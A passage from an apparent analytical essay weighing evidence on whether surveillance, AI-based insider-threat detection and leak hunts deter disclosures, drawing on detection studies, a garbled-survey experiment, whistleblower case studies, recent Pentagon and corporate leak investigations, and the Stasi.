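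Researchers often make the task even easier by using data with a higher share of harmful cases. Kong and colleagues reported a precision of 95%, but their data had about two harmful days for every eight harmless ones. If only five days in every 10,000 were harmful, precision would fall to about 5% at the same error rates.

A nearly useless detector can also look accurate when a large share of the test cases are harmful. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) tested language models without training them on examples of misconduct. One model read ten events at a time and scored 17 risks, such as after-hours work, use of memory sticks and access to sensitive files. Another read the sequence of scores and labelled each group of events as harmful or harmless. The best combination caught 94% of the harmful groups, and 49% of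 the groups it labelled harmful were in fact harmful.

Because 46% of the groups were harmful, flagging every group would have given a precision of 46% and an F1 of 0.63, barely below the system's 0.64. The system wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless groups, judging by the reported figures. Its labels scored 0.146 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was hard, since many of the harmless groups came from just before or after an attack. The models were also small and compressed to save memory. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on an ordinary stream of mostly harmless activity.

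Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used a more realistic base rate of 1%. They created 385 system log entries with help from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, four of which showed an insider threat, then tested Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o three times each. Both models found all four threats every time, but Sonnet 3.7 also flagged between 35 and 42 of the 381 harmless entries, and GPT-4o flagged between 165 and 174. About nine in ten alarms were false even with the better model, and 1% is still 20 times the base rate in the example of five leakers among 10,000 staff. Newer models may well do better, but a test with four threats in a few hundred entries is too small to show whether any model is accurate enough to screen a large workforce.

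### Insiders who leave little trace

The simulated insiders mostly steal files or damage systems, which creates records. A conscientious official might instead read a plan as part of her job and describe the important part to a reporter from memory, outside work. If she copies nothing, works her usual hours and never mentions her doubts in the office chat, her employer's records may contain no sign of the leak. None of the tests measures how often software would find someone like her.

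Insiders who leave no trace at work limit how far the leak rate can fall, as do people whom tracing can't deter. If half of the people who would speak leave no trace, and the plotters find and silence 90% of the others, a leak rate of 1% falls only to 0.55%. The largest circle in the earlier example would then grow from five people to nine.

Software that reads messages might detect an employee's mood before she acts, but mood is poor evidence of what someone will do. OrgForge-IT counts flagging Tasha as a correct detection, although her listed conduct consists of resentment, odd hours and reading other departments' work, and she never sends anything to an outsider. An employee gathering evidence for a lawful complaint could look much the same. If her employer is hiding misconduct, a tool that flags her has done what the employer wanted, whether or not she would have gone to the press.

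A better test would put real people in a realistic job, give some of them a reason to disclose a secret, and see whether software could identify them before they spoke. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) describes an older dataset, APEX '07, that partly meets this standard. It recorded the work of eight ordinary analysts and five others who played malicious insiders, whose tasks were based on those of the ordinary analysts to make the two groups harder to tell apart. But the five were acting, so their behaviour can't show what software would detect in someone deciding for herself whether to speak.

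## Experiments and surveys on whether being watched stops people from speaking

Surveillance can keep people silent even if it never catches anyone, as long as they believe it might. To measure this directly, researchers would have to give real employees a dangerous secret, watch some of them more closely than others, and count who talked. That would hardly be ethical, so the evidence comes from experiments and surveys on less dangerous choices, such as reporting a supervisor or cheating at a task.

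### Deniable reports in a garment factory

The closest experiment changed how easily an employer could work out who had complained. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked whether a worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The company's leaders wanted the survey and were to see only the combined results, but workers could still fear that their answers would get back to the supervisor.

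About half of the workers answered in the ordinary way. The rest answered under a method called hard garbling, in which the survey system kept every "yes" but deliberately changed about one "no" in five to a "yes". Interviewers explained this before asking about harassment. Apart from the interviewer, nobody who saw a "yes" beside a worker's name could tell whether she had given that answer or the system had changed her "no".

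Suppose that 5 workers out of 100 say yes. The system changes 19 of the other 95 answers, so the file shows 24 complaints. A supervisor who got hold of it and picked one of the 24 would have about a one-in-five chance of picking someone who had really complained. The researchers can still recover the true total, because they know how much noise they added:

(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.05

Garbling also makes silence less safe, because the file may still list a worker who answers no as a complainant. Speaking therefore adds less to her risk. The same is true when inspectors sometimes visit without having received a report.

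An older method relies on the respondent to add the noise. She privately rolls a die, says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers honestly. But frightened people ignore the die and say no, and if enough of them do this, a yes becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling puts false complaints in the file even if every worker says no.

The table compares the garbled answers with those of workers whom interviewers asked directly, without extra small talk, while recording their team and supervisor.

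| Kind of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The two large percentage increases start from very small numbers, because 1.5% and 1.8% of a comparison group of roughly 400 are about six and seven people. The increase in percentage points is more reliable. For physical harassment, the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points, and even the low end would more than double the number of reports.

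If the garbled answers are honest, direct questioning silenced about three quarters of the workers who were willing to report physical or sexual harassment when they had deniability, and a little under a third of those willing to report threats. Judging by what workers told the interviewers, the company's own complaint channels would have picked up only between a sixth and about a quarter of the cases that the garbled survey found.

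Deniability worked better than not asking workers to name their team or supervisor, which had no clear effect. The interviewers had called workers on numbers from the personnel department, so workers may have doubted that leaving out the team would keep them anonymous. Friendly conversation before the sensitive questions also had no clear overall effect, and it may have put some men off, since all the interviewers were women.

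The script that explained garbling also assured workers that reporting was safe, so the assurance, rather than the garbling, might have increased reports of harassment. To check, the interviewers then asked both groups directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbled group reported this no more often than the other, which suggests that its members understood which answers the method protected. Confusion doesn't explain the result either. About 9% of the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but treating all of those workers' harassment answers as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't settle whether the assurance caused the increases, and they propose a trial that uses the same script but guarantees only one yes in a hundred.

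Whether workers trusted the noise or the reassurance matters less for leak hunting, because deterrence depends on the risk a person thinks she is running. It matters more that the experiment made workers feel safer than usual, while leak hunters try to make people feel less safe. Workers who complained even when asked directly had already accepted the ordinary risk and may be hard to frighten further. So the experiment is good evidence that fear of identification suppresses reports, but it can't show how many more reports extra monitoring would suppress.

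These workers were also in a very different position from members of a conspiracy. They were victims rather than bystanders, and they only had to answer a question from someone who phoned them. A conspirator who wants to talk has to find someone to tell, convince that person and perhaps risk her own life.

Garbling would also be awkward to use against a coup. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to a garbled complaint, such as sending the manager on a training course, because dismissing anyone on such weak evidence would be unfair. If garbling makes a fifth of all officers appear to report treason, the authorities can't arrest everyone named in those reports. They could only look for units where the share is well above a fifth, and a small group of plotters spread across many units might never raise the share that far in any of them.

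A person who speaks may also want to know whether anyone will back her up. Among the workers surveyed in the study, a team with one reported victim had a second in only 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the kind of harassment. Many of the victims who appeared to be alone probably had fellow victims who weren't surveyed, because the calculation covered about seven workers per team and the teams had 53 members on average.

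### When monitoring backfires

Surveillance can also give people new reasons to act against their employer, and in the earlier model enough resentment could cancel the benefit of silencing them. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that suggest surveillance can provoke misconduct. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal equipment. The survey alone is weak evidence of cause, because managers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave. In the second study, the researchers gave 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those told they were being watched cheated more, but the article doesn't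 give the size of the difference.

Thiel and colleagues think monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to hold the administrator overseeing the surveillance responsible for the participants' own behavior. The effect shrank when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

This could affect disclosures in two ways, neither of which the two studies tested. An employee with a grudge might leak more readily if she felt less bound by her own standards. One who would otherwise have spoken from conscience might decide that her superiors were responsible for the wrongdoing and stay quiet. If both happened, monitoring would increase leaks of legitimate secrets while reducing whistleblowing, which would be the worst result for the public.

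Other experiments show ordinary deterrence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a call centre that let its staff believe it was checking their calls less closely than it really was. Cheating rose, but a substantial number of employees didn't take advantage, so the threat of detection wasn't what had been keeping them honest.

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked only the quality of their work. Checking improved quality only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, and it made the students less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of the students stole. Monitoring seems to deter best when it covers the forbidden act and punishment is likely to follow. An employer's checks don't cover a conversation with a reporter after work, so that conversation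 is more like the theft.

Two reviews of the wider research on electronic monitoring found small average effects. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, monitoring had a correlation of about −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as theft and deliberate slowness. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), which covers 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers' attitudes were better where monitoring was open and less invasive.

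A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring barely changes the average employee, but people who leak aren't average, and a small shift across a whole workforce can make a bigger difference at the extremes. Suppose that would-be leakers are the most disaffected 1% of staff, that disaffection follows a bell curve, and that monitoring raises everyone's disaffection by the same amount. A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, which would raise the share of staff past the same threshold from 1% to about 1.6%. Monitoring would then have to silence about three in eight would-be leakers to keep the number who leak from rising.

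This calculation is only a rough guide because it applies a figure for ordinary misconduct to disclosure. It suggests that resentment could cancel much of the effect of weak surveillance, but not that it would defeat surveillance that silenced nine people out of ten. Managers in the underlying studies mostly wanted to measure performance. Staff might react more angrily to a search for traitors, or accept it more easily if they agreed that the secret deserved protection.

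People may resent being monitored by software more than by a human supervisor. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments in which participants remembered being monitored, came up with ideas while being watched, or imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm tended to feel less free and criticize the surveillance more than those monitored by a person, and in two of the experiments they also said they were more inclined to resist it. They objected less when they heard that the monitoring was meant to help them improve. But participants risked nothing by resisting a call-centre monitor in an imaginary job, and none of the experiments measured whether people would report wrongdoing. A usurper who replaced human watchers with AI might make the rest of the circle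 somewhat angrier, if they knew about it.

### Chilling effects after the Snowden disclosures

People sometimes avoid lawful activities because they think the government is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 made it possible to look for this effect, because millions of people learned about the NSA's surveillance at once. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

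Views of these articles fell by roughly 20% to 30% after June 2013, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects, which Penney used for comparison, showed no similar break. But interest in terrorism follows the news, so the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have pushed traffic up just before the disclosures, and some decline would have followed anyway. Page counts also don't show whether readers stayed away out of fear or because they had lost interest.

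Even if fear caused the whole drop, readers gave up little by skipping an encyclopaedia article. A tiny risk may put off someone mildly curious about car bombs, but it would make no difference to a person who believes she can prevent a crime. Penney's study therefore suggests that awareness of surveillance can change behaviour on a large scale even when hardly anyone faces punishment, but it offers little evidence about people with a strong reason to speak.

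Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, which both campaign against mass surveillance, gathered second-hand evidence about actual sources for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014). They interviewed 42 lawyers and 46 journalists, many of whom covered intelligence and national security. Journalists said officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters. Reporters were turning to encryption, disposable phones and meetings in person, and stories took longer to report.

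These interviews come closer to actual leaking than the experiments do, but they record journalists' impressions, not a count of disclosures. A reporter notices when a regular contact stops returning calls but can't know about a stranger who decided not to call. The journalists also blamed several things, including NSA surveillance, leak prosecutions and the new insider-threat programmes, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of an agency watching its own staff. If officials became wary of discussing even harmless subjects, they were probably deterred from disclosing wrongdoing as well as legitimate secrets. Not everyone was silenced, since hundreds of government employees and contractors contacted Hannah Natanson more than a decade later.

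### Whistleblowers who did not hide

People who spoke despite a serious risk show the limits of deterrence most clearly. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to establish what each person did and why.

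Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. Two of them, Reality Winner and Chelsea Manning, later lost it, Manning after confiding in an acquaintance who informed the authorities. At least 87% of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive, but many had other motives too, and at least a third bore a grudge. Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this, for instance by comparing accounts from different people, but motives are hard to verify from outside.

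Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, depending on whether cases with uncertain evidence are counted. The most common forms were harassment and unfair dismissal, and at least four people received death threats.

At least 13 of these people feared retaliation, but only four sought anonymity, so at least nine were afraid and still didn't try to hide. Under the condition for speaking described earlier, better tracing can't deter people who value being heard that much. Others may have misjudged the danger. Beri and Baker suggest that severe stress affected many people's decisions, and that a few may have gone public for protection, because an employer's punishment of a well-known critic would be visible to others.

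Half of the whistleblowers first took their concerns to someone inside the organization, although at least 83% had gone outside by their last attempt. A plotter may not need software to find a doubtful colleague if she comes to him first, and he then has time to isolate her before she approaches anybody else. But at least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so a plotter who expects two years of preparation can't count on insiders waiting that long to report.

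Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, so taking part doesn't guarantee silence. It may well make silence more likely, but to find out, researchers would need to know how many colleagues who also took part kept quiet.

### The people missing from the lists

Beri and Baker warn that their cases are famous and successful ones, which makes the 13% figure a poor estimate for whistleblowers in general. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 employees discover serious wrongdoing. Of these, 900 say nothing, 60 report it anonymously and 40 report it under their own names. Public lists later include half of the open whistleblowers, who make better news stories, but only one in twenty of the anonymous ones. The lists then contain 20 open cases and three anonymous ones, so 13% of the listed whistleblowers sought anonymity, compared with 60% of all those who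 reported.

The 900 employees who stayed silent don't appear on the lists. If tighter surveillance had frightened 50 more people into silence, the lists could be shorter but otherwise look much the same. Thirty cases of people who spoke up can therefore show that deterrence sometimes fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet, but it was too patchy to publish.

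The missing anonymous cases also distort the figures for retaliation. An employer can't easily punish someone it never identifies, so the share of all whistleblowers who suffer retaliation may be lower than 57%. A dismissal or a death threat can also make a case famous, so anyone who judges the risk from famous cases will probably overestimate it.

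## Leak hunts observed in governments and companies

Leak hunts by governments and companies involve real secrets and real punishments, which experimenters can't ethically reproduce. But they aren't designed as studies, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed officials with their own reasons for talking.

### Polygraphs at the Pentagon

In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who coordinate American war plans and operations. The Joint Staff has between 1,500 and 2,000 members, according to ABP Live's *Pentagon Conducts Polygraph Tests On 50 US Military Staff*, so investigators tested about one in 35. The tests followed news reports that the war with Iran was using up long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan,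 Entous and Haberman, cites officials briefed on the tests. Investigators reportedly asked people whether they had disclosed classified information to the press and whether they had talked about the munitions.

The administration had a plausible security case for the investigation, because an enemy who knows that interceptors are running short can plan an attack accordingly. A source in CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* said that very few people had access to the figures and that officials worried one of those people might be working for a foreign intelligence service. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, wouldn't discuss the investigation but said that securing classified information was critical to the safety of American troops. Voters also have an interest in knowing that a war is depleting the country's weapons, so people will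 disagree about whether this leak did more harm than good.

People familiar with the investigation told the *New York Times* that it also seemed meant to deter others from talking to journalists. It followed nearly a year and a half of threats. In March 2025, after the press learned of a classified briefing on China planned for Elon Musk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly shouted at the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs and threatened him with a polygraph test, which the chairman never took. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* describes similar efforts elsewhere that year. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, ordered polygraphs for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail and for other employees. The Department of Homeland Security used polygraphs widely and reportedly tested even the acting head of its disaster agency.

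In 2025 the Pentagon also drafted a non-disclosure agreement for more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, according to AlterNet's *'Fear in the workplace'*. The draft covered "non-public information", a much wider category than classified information. That could include evidence of waste or misconduct whose release would endanger nobody, so the agreement might deter whistleblowing more than it protected secrets. News reports in May 2026 described another draft agreement, for all federal employees.

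In July 2026 Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to identify and prosecute leakers. He gave Pentagon staff two days to answer its requests for records. The polygraph tests began the following month.

### The dismissal of General Sylvia

The hunt's most prominent result so far came in late October, when Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy. *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) describes an internal Pentagon report on the case. Sylvia allegedly began giving information to *Wall Street Journal* reporter Michael Gordon at the Pentagon in the fall of 2025. After the Pentagon barred the *Journal* and other outlets from the building, the two met at a diner in Arlington, Virginia. Sylvia allegedly briefed Gordon aloud there on aid to Ukraine, using notes he had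 taken from a secret report. According to the internal report, he failed four polygraphs and admitted the contacts in more than two hours of recorded interviews.

If this account is right, investigators found a source whom software would probably have missed, because a senior planner has good reason to read a report about Ukraine and he passed on its contents in a conversation outside the office. The polygraph may have helped mainly by pressuring him to confess, since his admission is much stronger evidence than the test results. Even so, investigators identified him only about a year after he allegedly started leaking.

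Unnamed officials have given conflicting accounts of the case. Daily Sabah's *US defense chief fires senior general over alleged classified leaks* quotes one who said Sylvia had failed three polygraphs, not four. After the August tests, two sources told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media. That could still be true if Sylvia failed in a later round. According to The Blaze's *Hegseth fires top military planner for allegedly leaking classified war info* (2026), two Pentagon sources said the accusations against him were untrue. Others, cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed*, thought he might have spoken only in general terms to avoid disclosing classified details, as senior officers routinely do with reporters. By mid-November the army was considering military charges, but nobody had charged him.

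The case is also ambiguous evidence about deterrence. Sylvia allegedly started talking months after Hegseth began threatening senior officers with polygraphs, so those threats didn't stop him. But he says that when Gordon messaged him on Signal in June or July 2026, he deleted the message without replying. The growing hunt may have frightened him by then, or he may have had nothing to add. He also had an obvious reason to tell investigators he hadn't answered.

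The investigators looked beyond military secrets. Caputo reports that Sylvia's one recorded discussion with Greg Jaffe of the *New York Times* was about Hegseth's unexplained removal of military leaders. Sources said the discussion might break a rule against conduct unbecoming an officer. According to the Hindustan Times' *Top Pentagon military planner fired by Hegseth admitted sharing classified information*, Sylvia also acknowledged being one of 20 officials cited in an article critical of the Pentagon's leadership. Other officers could reasonably conclude that criticizing their superiors to a reporter is risky even if they reveal nothing classified.

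They could also see that punishment doesn't depend on a conviction. Before any court heard the evidence, Sylvia lost his job and officials discussed his failed tests with the press. This raises S, the penalty in the earlier condition for speaking, and makes punishment likely even when the evidence is too weak to prosecute.

### Leaks about the leak hunts

Disclosures continued throughout the campaign. Officials told reporters about the August polygraphs within weeks. On October 28, the day *The Atlantic* reported Sylvia's firing, Reuters reported an internal military estimate that replacing the munitions used against Iran would cost more than $29 billion. Two months earlier, investigators had asked the Joint Staff about leaks on the same subject.

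In November, Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, called together political appointees from the Justice Department's leadership offices and told them that one of them was a leaker. She reportedly gave them 48 hours to confess and warned that anyone who didn't come forward could face a polygraph. Bloomberg soon obtained an account of the meeting. The department defended the warning, saying that leaks about investigations can endanger the public and help criminals. Those present included advisers who had helped carry out the president's plans for the department, so choosing loyal staff had not been enough to keep even the threat secret.

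Some of the leaks came from people who supported the hunt. Someone shared the internal report on Sylvia with Axios, and a Pentagon official told reporters that he had failed polygraphs. Lawyers quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) thought this disclosure might have been illegal. Pozen argues that prosecutions are rare because senior officials benefit from leaks and so tolerate them, and this seems to apply even during a crackdown. Anyone counting anonymous quotations to judge whether the hunt worked would have to separate the leaks its leaders wanted from those they were trying to stop.

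The Pentagon may also have punished the wrong people. Its first leak investigation under Hegseth, in 2025, ended with the departure of senior officials Dan Caldwell, Darin Selnick and Colin Carroll. Joe Kasper, then Hegseth's chief of staff, took part in the investigation but now believes there was no evidence against them, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth's Former Chief of Staff Calls for His Resignation*. A senior Pentagon official dismissed his account as "made up gossip". Kasper's change of mind doesn't prove that the three were innocent, but the Justice Department brought no case after the Pentagon referred an earlier set of suspected leakers to it. If they were innocent, the investigation removed three officials without finding the real source.

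Officials told the *New York Times* that the investigations had added to distrust inside the Pentagon. Distrust could help a leader keep insiders from acting together by making officers afraid to share doubts with colleagues. It could also make officers less willing to protect that leader's secrets. The polygraphs did not measure which effect was larger.

### A proposal to search spies' messages with AI

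Language models can search for disloyal staff on a larger scale than polygraphs can, because a model can read a whole agency's messages while an examiner can question only a few people a day. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, set up the Director's Initiatives Group, a small team that reported to her. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the group had sought access to intelligence agencies' emails and chat logs and wanted to use AI to find people working against the administration's agenda.

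Gabbard's office disputed the account and said the group's purpose was to expose unauthorized disclosures and end the political misuse of intelligence, both reasonable aims. The report shows at most that the group asked for the messages. There is no confirmed case of the group using AI to identify a leaker.

The alleged purpose matters more than whether the group succeeded. Investigators hunting a leak start with published information and look for its source, but a search for people who oppose an agenda can start without any disclosure and could flag an analyst for objecting to an unlawful order. The same messages and model would work for either search, so an outsider would struggle to tell which one an agency was running.

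### Company leak hunts

Companies usually face fewer obstacles than governments in finding and punishing leakers. They own the systems their staff use for messages, and most American employers can dismiss someone without proving misconduct in court.

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had a ChatGPT-based tool for tracing leaks. Its security staff give the tool a news article, and it compares the text with internal documents, emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It then identifies the files or channels that contain the same information and lists who had access to them.

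An investigator could do the same work by hand, but it might take days for each article. A language model can also match facts that a reporter has reworded. The output is only a list of people who could have known the information. It can leave out the real source if she heard the information in a corridor or a colleague showed it to her, and it doesn't reveal which person on the list spoke to the reporter. Nobody has confirmed that the tool has caught anyone.

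Such a tool is more useful when the lists are shorter, and OpenAI had already taken steps that would shorten them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the company restricted sensitive projects to named staff. While it was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. An investigator learns very little from finding a document that 2,000 people can read. If only 30 people can read it, the company can interview them all, and those employees know that it can.

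OpenAI has legitimate reasons for these restrictions, because rivals and foreign governments would like to copy its technology. But an employee who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model would be on the same short list of suspects as one who sold its design. The restrictions also reduce the number of colleagues who might notice the danger.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, relied more openly on punishment. In February 2025 it said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. Those dismissed were fewer than one in 3,000 of its more than 70,000 staff. News outlets covered the dismissals widely, so every employee could learn that the company was looking for leakers. Even so, in June reporters obtained Mark Zuckerberg's internal memo about a new AI laboratory.

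Apple had tried a similar warning in 2018. It told staff in a memo that it had caught 29 leakers the previous year, that 12 of them had been arrested, and that leakers could find it very hard to get another job. An employee passed the memo to Bloomberg, which published it. When Tim Cook, then the chief executive, wrote to staff in 2021 to complain about leaks, reporters obtained that message too.

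Apple didn't say how many leakers it had failed to catch, so the figure of 29 doesn't show what share it caught. In a recorded staff briefing that The Outline published in 2017, Apple's security team said that thefts of metal cases for unreleased products fell from 387 in 2014 to 57 in 2015 and four in 2016. That is a large fall, but Apple could search workers for a metal case as they left the factory, which it couldn't do for information they remembered. The team also said that 2016 was the first year in which more leaks came from Apple's own offices than from its suppliers.

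Other employers buy message analysis as a service. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose software analyses workplace messages. Aware said it held data on about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. Its main analytics product measures the mood of groups, for instance after a policy change, without naming individuals. A separate product can identify people whose messages meet the employer's chosen definition of risk. These figures show that large companies already accept automated reading of staff messages as routine, but not that it prevents leaks, which is only one of several reasons for buying it.

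### How Hewlett-Packard's hunt became the scandal

Hewlett-Packard found its leaker, but the hunt left the company far worse off. In 2005 and 2006 its chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know which director was talking to the press. Investigators working for the company impersonated directors and journalists to get their call records from phone companies, a practice called pretexting. They also posed as a disgruntled insider and emailed a reporter at the technology news site CNET, hiding tracking software in the email to see where she forwarded it.

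The call records pointed to George Keyworth, a director who had spoken to CNET about a management retreat for an article that did the company little harm. When Dunn presented the findings to the board in May 2006, another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest. He then pressed the company to tell regulators why he had left, and the story became public in September.

Dunn and Keyworth left the board. California prosecutors charged Dunn and four others, but a judge later dismissed the case against her. The company paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims. Congress held hearings and made pretexting for phone records a federal crime.

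Perkins was not the leaker, but the hunt gave him something to disclose and a reason to disclose it. It had also created a second secret, much more damaging than the first, which directors, lawyers, company security staff and outside detectives knew. A would-be usurper who hires people to watch his circle takes the same risk. Software that searches logs the organization already has would need fewer people and no impersonation, but somebody must still receive the result and act on it. Perkins already knew that Dunn was looking for the leaker, but he turned against her when he heard the result and how investigators had obtained it.

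### Measuring whether a hunt reduces leaks

Leak hunts may silence many insiders even when memos and polygraph stories keep leaking, because a story needs only one willing source. Suppose ten officials know about a polygraph test and each has a 30% chance of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the hunt frightens them enough to cut each official's chance of speaking to 10%, the story still gets out 65% of the time. The hunt has silenced two thirds of the people who would have spoken, yet a newspaper reader would hardly notice. The published articles therefore can't show whether the Pentagon's hunt stopped no calls to reporters or hundreds.

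The opposite mistake is to assume that a hunt caused any fall in leaks that follows it. Leaders usually order hunts after an unusually bad run of leaks. If an agency averages 10 leaks a month and its director orders a hunt after a month with 20, the next month's total would probably be closer to 10 even without the hunt. At the Pentagon, the number of stories could also fall because reporters lost their access to the building, or because the fighting paused and there was less to leak.

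A useful test would therefore have to start counting leaks well before the hunt and use the same definition of a leak throughout. It would have to exclude disclosures that leaders authorized, and count reports of wrongdoing separately from leaks of legitimate secrets. It would also have to run for a long time. The table is based on an average of ten leaks a month before the hunt, with leaks occurring independently of one another. It shows the size of the expected change, measured in standard deviations. A change of less than about two could easily be chance.

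| Fall caused by the hunt | Comparing one month before and after | Comparing one year before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| A third | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| A half | 1.3 | 4.5 |

If a hunt halved the number of leaks, researchers could not detect the drop after a month, and they would struggle to detect a fall of a fifth even after a year. Real leaks often cluster because one source may supply several stories, so researchers would need more data than the table suggests.

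They would also need a comparison group, such as another department that was involved in the same war but hadn't started a hunt. If leaks fell from 120 to 60 a year in the first department and from 100 to 80 in the second, the first would have had 96 leaks a year had it followed the second's trend. The hunt might therefore account for a fall of about 38%, from 96 to 60. This comparison would exaggerate the effect if reporters who lost sources in the first department found replacements in the second.

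The closest public figures count the leaks of classified information that American agencies reported to the Justice Department as possible crimes. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, obtained the totals. Agencies reported about 39 leaks a year on average under President Obama, then 120 in 2017, when the first Trump administration announced a crackdown, and 88 in 2018. The fall from 2017 to 2018 is about 2.2 standard deviations, slightly more than chance would easily explain. But agencies decide which leaks to report, and a crackdown may make them report more. The totals also leave out unclassified disclosures, including most evidence of ordinary misconduct.

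The most useful data on deterrence would come from the people who stayed silent. Researchers could use a garbling method like the one in the Bangladeshi factories to ask staff whether they had considered disclosing something in the past year and decided against it. They could ask separately about wrongdoing and about other secrets, before and after a hunt, and ask those who kept quiet whether they had feared being identified. An agency confident that its hunt protected only legitimate secrets would risk little from such a survey.

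## Secret police and informers: evidence from authoritarian regimes

A company can dismiss a leaker, and an American agency can prosecute one if it has enough evidence. Secret police could go much further. They imprisoned people, ruined careers and punished relatives, and some watched whole populations more closely than an insider-threat programme watches its staff. Their history gives some idea of what surveillance achieves when penalties are severe.

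### How the Stasi worked

East Germany founded its Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) in February 1950. According to BStU, the German agency that looked after the Stasi's files, the ministry had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 "unofficial collaborators", or informers, by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, an estimate that a historian had recently raised from 174,000. It puts the total over the state's lifetime at about 620,000.

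This was an extraordinary density for a country of about 16 million people. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens calculated the number of inhabitants per member of various internal security services.

| Service | Inhabitants per member |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 5,830 |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 5,090 |
| Nazi Germany's Gestapo, about 1940 | 2,000 |
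| East Germany, officers only | 166 |
| East Germany, with informers | 67 |
| North Korea, with informers, 2012 | 40 |

Stasi informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs, reported on friends and colleagues, and regularly met a Stasi officer in secret. The Stasi chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) explains that some people agreed out of conviction and others for personal advantage, and that the Stasi rarely forced anyone. Officers combined these reports with information from opened letters and tapped telephones in files that fill more than 100 kilometres of shelves.

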